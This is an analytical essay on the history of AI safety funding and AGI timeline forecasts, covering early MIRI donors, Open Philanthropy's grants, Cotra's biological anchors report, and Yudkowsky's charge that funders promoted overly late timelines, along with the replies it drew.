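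### The first donors

Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky in 2000 and provided its first funding. They were backing his race against nanotechnology, so their funding is the clearest case of an early timeline attracting money.

Later donors seem to have cared less about when AGI would arrive. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered in 2006 to match $100,000 of donations, and MIRI later credited his foundation with about $1.6 million in total. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel listed several possible disasters and said he worried most that the Singularity would take too long. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and had given MIRI more than $600,000 by 2019. He was persuaded mainly by the argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous by default, which does not depend on when such AI arrives.

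GiveWell declined to recommend the institute. Karnofsky explained why in May 2012 in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", which became the most upvoted LessWrong article up to that time, according to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*. His main objection was that an AI with a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous even if brilliant theorists had checked the design, because one undetected mistake could be fatal. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer possibility, "tool AI", which would show people an answer without acting on it, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He also found the institute's picture of the future improbable because it required many separate assumptions to be true.

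Karnofsky was just as critical of the organization. He thought it had few impressive accomplishments or endorsements and an unjustified faith in its own rationality. None of these objections depended on long AGI timelines.

Elon Musk supplied the first very large sum. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That summer the nonprofit awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, using Musk's money and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. In a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge in November 2014, Musk had put the risk of something seriously dangerous happening "in the five year timeframe", or ten years at most. But most of the money went to university researchers, and someone who expected AGI in mid-century could have supported the same projects.

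### A one in ten chance within twenty years

In May 2016, Karnofsky published Open Philanthropy's case for prioritizing AI. He estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area without this belief, but that it was "important to prioritize the cause as highly as we're planning to". Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, quotes the passage in a reply to Yudkowsky.

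This estimate is compatible with a very late median. On a log-normal curve with σ = 1, a 10% chance within 20 years implies a median wait of about 72 years, until 2088. Karnofsky was therefore basing a large commitment on the early end of his distribution. The technical advisers he relied on most were Amodei, Steinhardt and the researcher Chris Olah. He warned that they were his friends, were early in their careers and were not representative of AI researchers.

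Open Philanthropy's grant records include the following awards from these years:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute's research competition | $1.2 million |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years |
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
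| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown | $55 million over five years |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million over two years |

The OpenAI grant is the hardest to explain by a belief that AGI was far off. Open Philanthropy announced it in March 2017 and expected to benefit mainly from a close partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat for Karnofsky. Influence over a company founded just over a year earlier is much more valuable if that company may build AGI than if AGI is thirty years away and other companies may be ahead by then. Personal ties are another possible explanation. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI.

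The grant, which Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* dates to 2016, was controversial enough that the episode lists whether Karnofsky regrets it among the topics discussed. In the interview, Karnofsky describes his specialty as finding tremendously important ideas that other people ignore. That approach is a reason to fund AI safety at almost any date, as long as few others are funding it.

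Few others were funding AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* collects estimates of about $9 million in total AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI alone was $10 million a year, so the 2017 figure evidently doesn't count all of it as safety spending. The estimates use different methods, but spending clearly grew quickly while Open Philanthropy's leaders still thought AGI was probably decades away.

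### How the brain gave a date near 2050

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that tried to use biology to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She used a demanding definition, which Matthew Barnett quotes in a reply to Yudkowsky: software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or 20 to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and how much somebody could afford to buy. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when somebody can afford the computation it requires.

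Nobody knew how much computation was required, so Cotra made six guesses, which she called anchors. Three are based on a neural network about as powerful as a human brain and differ in how long it must act before it gets useful feedback. Training takes relatively little computation if feedback comes within a few seconds, but each lesson requires far more if feedback takes months or years, as it does when someone runs a company.

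The table gives Cotra's median compute requirement for each anchor, assuming 2020 methods, and the weight she gave each anchor. The last column gives a simplified calculation of the year when somebody could afford that much compute.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight | Affordable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to adulthood, adjusted upward because AI may learn less efficiently | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
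| Brain-sized network with quick feedback | 10³¹ | 20% | 2036 |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2043 |
| Brain-sized network with moderately slow feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Brain-sized network with very slow feedback | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2063 |
| Computation in all animal brains throughout evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | after 2070 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six were too low. She assumed that better methods would halve each requirement every two to three and a half years, until it had fallen by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

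To estimate how much computation would be affordable, she assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she assumed spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest national economy, and then grow with that economy at 3% a year. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and she expected this number to double every two and a half years.

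In 2044, for example, 1% of the American economy would be about $430 billion, and a dollar would buy about 7.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. That sum would therefore buy 3.3 × 10³¹ operations. By then, better methods would have reduced the fourth anchor's requirement a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹ operations, so a company could just afford it.

Adding the weights in order of date gives 35% by 2043 and 65% by 2044, so the simplified calculation has a median of 2044. Cotra used a wide probability distribution for each requirement instead of a single figure, and her median was near 2050.

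The date is not very sensitive to the biology. If the fourth anchor is a hundred times too high, correcting it moves the year only from 2044 to 2038. Assumptions about progress matter about as much. Cotra's main evidence on efficiency was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match the 2012 Toronto program halved every 16 months. Using that faster rate for the fourth anchor, with no limit on how far the requirement can fall, gives 2039.

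### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky responded in December 2021 with an imaginary dialogue, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. The computation in all animal brains throughout evolution, for instance, may show only how wasteful natural selection is.

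He also objected to the assumption that the computation needed for AGI would decline smoothly. That amount depends on methods nobody has discovered yet, and a single discovery could reduce it enormously. Yudkowsky compared the report to Moravec's forecasts and pointed out that the report's median was thirty years away, the same wait Charles Platt had mocked AI enthusiasts for promising.

In 2025 Yudkowsky summarized his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know", and added that if she insisted on knowing which way she was wrong, her dates were too late. Karnofsky had replied in 2021 that he valued Cotra's report mainly for setting bounds on the date. On that reading, the report gave a reason to doubt that transformative AI would arrive after this century, and its exact median mattered less.

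Rohin Shah, by then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended the report in the 2025 discussion, saying its way of predicting timelines was bad but better than all the others. Cotra's method assumes that human inventions lag behind their natural counterparts by roughly similar amounts in different fields. Shah said this seemed to "kinda sorta" work in a few cases where the answer was known, but he called the evidence in the eight-page document very small and fragile. He wanted more examples and a check on whether the gap had stayed similar over time.

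Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), says the report correctly predicted the AI boom and the importance of scale, but that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. He cites a later analysis that found Cotra had underestimated how fast effective computation (computing power combined with better methods) would grow. At least part of the mistake was therefore in her figures for progress, which anyone could replace while keeping the method.

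Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI, recalled in the discussion with Yudkowsky that he had changed each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to the one he believed and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky answered that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, people were evidently starting from an intuition and then looking for numbers to fit. Kokotajlo said the model had changed his intuitions. A model this flexible is weak evidence for any particular year, but two people can use it to find which numbers they disagree about. Yudkowsky was right that the report could not settle the date and that its median was probably too late, but "never works" is too harsh for a method that helped Kokotajlo reach a better estimate.

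Yudkowsky's own implied dates were much earlier. Shortly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. One commenter took this to mean a median of about 2028 for human extinction, which is roughly consistent with his bet against Caplan. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would prove more accurate than Cotra if AI capable of killing everyone and running the economy arrived before 2037, and put the chance of it arriving by then at about 55%. The tweet was partly a joke, so its accuracy is even harder to judge than that of Cotra's median.

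### The charge

Yudkowsky posted his accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong and asked people to contradict it. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in Oxford in particular, had overestimated how long AGI would take to arrive and underestimated its danger. He also believed that these views had then controlled funding, and that the people who held them had promoted them at the expense of sounder ones.

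His main example on AGI timelines was Cotra's report. He chose a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, as his example on the danger. It put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that these two reports represented the views that would determine MIRI's chances of funding.

He also said he would change his mind if, before ChatGPT's release, someone with real power over substantial funding had a median timeline of less than thirty years or put the chance of what he called "utter AI ruin" above 10%. He would also change it if Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He would not count as evidence invitations to dissenters, forum posts by mid-level staff, or public statements that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

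Yudkowsky considered such statements part of the harm. He compared them to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship who interrupts the call to the lifeboats to announce a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. The comparison works if the expert delays the passengers. But Open Philanthropy had given its 10% figure as a reason to spend more, and Shlegeris argued that it was among the main groups acting on the possibility that the ship would sink sooner.

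Cotton-Barratt disputed the claim about promotion. He had seen the reports as earnest attempts by people at Open Philanthropy to work out the truth and let others examine their reasoning, though he admitted it was somewhat confusing that they worked for a big funder. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest but thought they had still ended up with beliefs that suited their funders and friends, because they didn't realize how hard this was to avoid.

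### What did the staff believe?

Shah broadly accepted Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy. He replied that if one had to give the institution a single set of beliefs in about 2020, it would be a median timeline of about thirty years and a risk of about 10%, though this left out a great deal of disagreement among the staff. Shlegeris said many staff members had medians under thirty years and put the risk above 10%, and that most people working on AI-risk grants had thought Carlsmith's estimate too low.

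In his reply to Yudkowsky, MacAskill also recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report. He said that in 2017 some of their close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years. This fits with the 2018 talk at which two people close to Open Philanthropy demanded secrecy about short timelines. The commenter who described the talk thought such secrecy had significantly affected the organization's public position.

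Karnofsky's own forecasts are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, referred him to a November 2021 post that gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. His median was therefore 39 years away. This was later than Cotra's, which matches what Yudkowsky had recalled about Open Philanthropy's leadership. By 2025 Karnofsky put the chance at more than 50% by about 2031. He said that few people had made comparably specific forecasts that looked more correct, but conceded that Kokotajlo had been closer in an earlier exchange between them.

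In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. According to the announcement, the judges' probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45%, so even after ChatGPT their medians were all more than twenty years away. But a median of 25 years would still satisfy Yudkowsky's test, so these figures don't contradict Shlegeris.

Some of the staff's published views did change before ChatGPT. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, which forecast a faster path to transformative AI than Cotra had, came out two months after ChatGPT. But someone who helped build its model said the basic argument had existed since December 2021, so it is unlikely that the staff adopted earlier dates only when they became fashionable. Yudkowsky, however, had asked about power and promotion, and an employee's personal update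 and an unpublished spreadsheet are weak evidence of either.

The published record on the danger of AI is more mixed than Yudkowsky suggested. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were "under 10% or over 90%". Yudkowsky dismissed this as unhelpful, but Karnofsky was one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, and he was explicitly rejecting the low estimates that Yudkowsky accused the organization of promoting.

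The organization's dates also look somewhat later than they were because Cotra and Karnofsky were forecasting transformative AI, which on Cotra's definition might arrive years after a machine that can do most intellectual work. Barnett's median for transformative AI was still about 2045 in December 2025. Yudkowsky called Cotra's median a date for AGI, which overstates how long she expected AGI to take.

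For Oxford, the clearest counterexample to the charge is the 2017 exercise in which FHI staff gave a middle estimate of 2034. One commenter also mentioned a 2017 report for Finland's foreign ministry, written in cooperation with FHI, which cited a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, then 23 years away. But that figure came from Müller and Bostrom's poll, and the report included a warning that such estimates were unreliable.

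### What did Open Philanthropy pay for?

Shlegeris thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier dates or higher risks than Yudkowsky attributed to it. Staff considered those scenarios easier to influence, much as Cotton-Barratt had argued in 2015. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Shlegeris wrote that they would have made very different grants if they had done whatever was best assuming that AGI was more than thirty years away and the risk was below 10%. Shah agreed that Open Philanthropy's official beliefs had made little difference to its grants for technical research. Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away.

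All three had direct knowledge, but none was neutral. Open Philanthropy had funded both Redwood Research and the Berkeley center where Shah used to work.

The grants partly support them. The $30 million for OpenAI was a bet on one company, and it makes most sense if AGI might arrive fairly soon. The five-year grants to Berkeley and Georgetown are less informative, because people with early or late dates could have wanted a research center and a policy institute. Every grant in the table predates Cotra's report, so the report cannot have caused any of them. Its late dates may have been common inside the organization before 2020, but Karnofsky's 2016 statement shows that an early date could justify large grants anyway.

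MIRI received about $12 million in the three grants listed. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made the first. It considered amounts up to $1.5 million but chose $500,000, partly because of the signal that a larger grant would send. Yudkowsky gave a different reason for the small grant. Open Philanthropy raised its support in 2017 after an outstanding machine-learning researcher reviewed MIRI's work on logical uncertainty very favorably. Both decisions followed its opinion of the research, and neither required a change in the expected date of AGI. A commenter also reported a rumor that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility.

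Karnofsky denied that a better forecast would necessarily have led to better grants. He recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for technical research and less for policy, and that some wanted Open Philanthropy to spend as fast as it could. He thought both would often have been mistakes, even if AGI turned out to be a year away. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a reason for caution in policy that has little to do with timelines. The staff did not know whether tighter regulation would make a catastrophe more or less likely, and they were also unsure about the effect of faster AI development.

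### Did grantees tell the funder what it wanted to hear?

A funder's beliefs can also affect research indirectly, if people adjust their views to get money. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for superforecasters to be consulted, and Yudkowsky suspected the forecasters of doing this. He claimed they had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it then did. Another participant checked the tournament report that seemed to be the source and found the superforecasters had given at least 5%. Yudkowsky's own estimate had been 16%, and Christiano's 8%.

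The superforecasters did much worse on spending. In 2022 they expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already cost more than $100 million, according to the company's head, Sam Altman. Cotra's report had assumed $1 billion by 2025, which *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* described as too high. Forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would presumably have moved towards the $1 billion it had published, almost thirty times their forecast for 2024.

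Yudkowsky replied that Open Philanthropy may secretly have wanted people to disagree with it by predicting later dates and lower risk, and pointed out that all the prize money in its essay contest went to entries arguing for later dates or lower risk. The contest gives him some support, though it took place after ChatGPT's release, outside the period he was asking about. But the theory is very hard to test if forecasts close to the funder's view and forecasts far from it both count as signs of pressure. Yudkowsky conceded that he should move somewhat towards the simpler explanation, that the superforecasters were honest and bad at predicting AI.

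Steinhardt's experience points the same way. He commissioned forecasts of AI progress with Open Philanthropy's money, and the forecasters badly underestimated that progress. He also consulted some very good forecasters who focused on AI, and the actual results surprised them too. Shah recalled that when he was at Berkeley, someone from Open Philanthropy refused to tell him their view on a question because they didn't want researchers to copy their opinions. This frustrated him at the time. At least one grantmaker, then, was trying to prevent the effect Yudkowsky described, though Shah admitted that researchers might have conformed anyway.

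### Would earlier dates have meant more money?

Nobody in the discussion broke down Open Philanthropy's grants by the dates or levels of risk they were meant for. Shlegeris's claim about where most of the money went therefore rests on his own impression, and he said the claim was hard to define precisely. The grant records show who received money and often why, but not which projects staff turned down or people never proposed because they expected a refusal.

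The replies also leave open how much funding AI would have received if funders had expected AGI sooner. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his 10% estimate affected how highly he ranked AI. By the same reasoning, a 50% estimate should have raised its rank further and brought it more money sooner. A late median may therefore have limited total funding even if most grants were aimed at early AGI. But Shah remembered few projects that were ready for funding in 2020, so a larger budget may not have led to much more research.

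Yudkowsky's complaint is hardest to answer when it comes to public warnings. Open Philanthropy could prepare for early AGI through its grants while its best-known report gave the public a median estimate near 2050. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the current statement from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), describes a "strong possibility" that AI will soon outperform humans in nearly all cognitive domains. None of the replies cites an equally strong official statement from before ChatGPT. Shah said he didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund work that would have spread such a message earlier.
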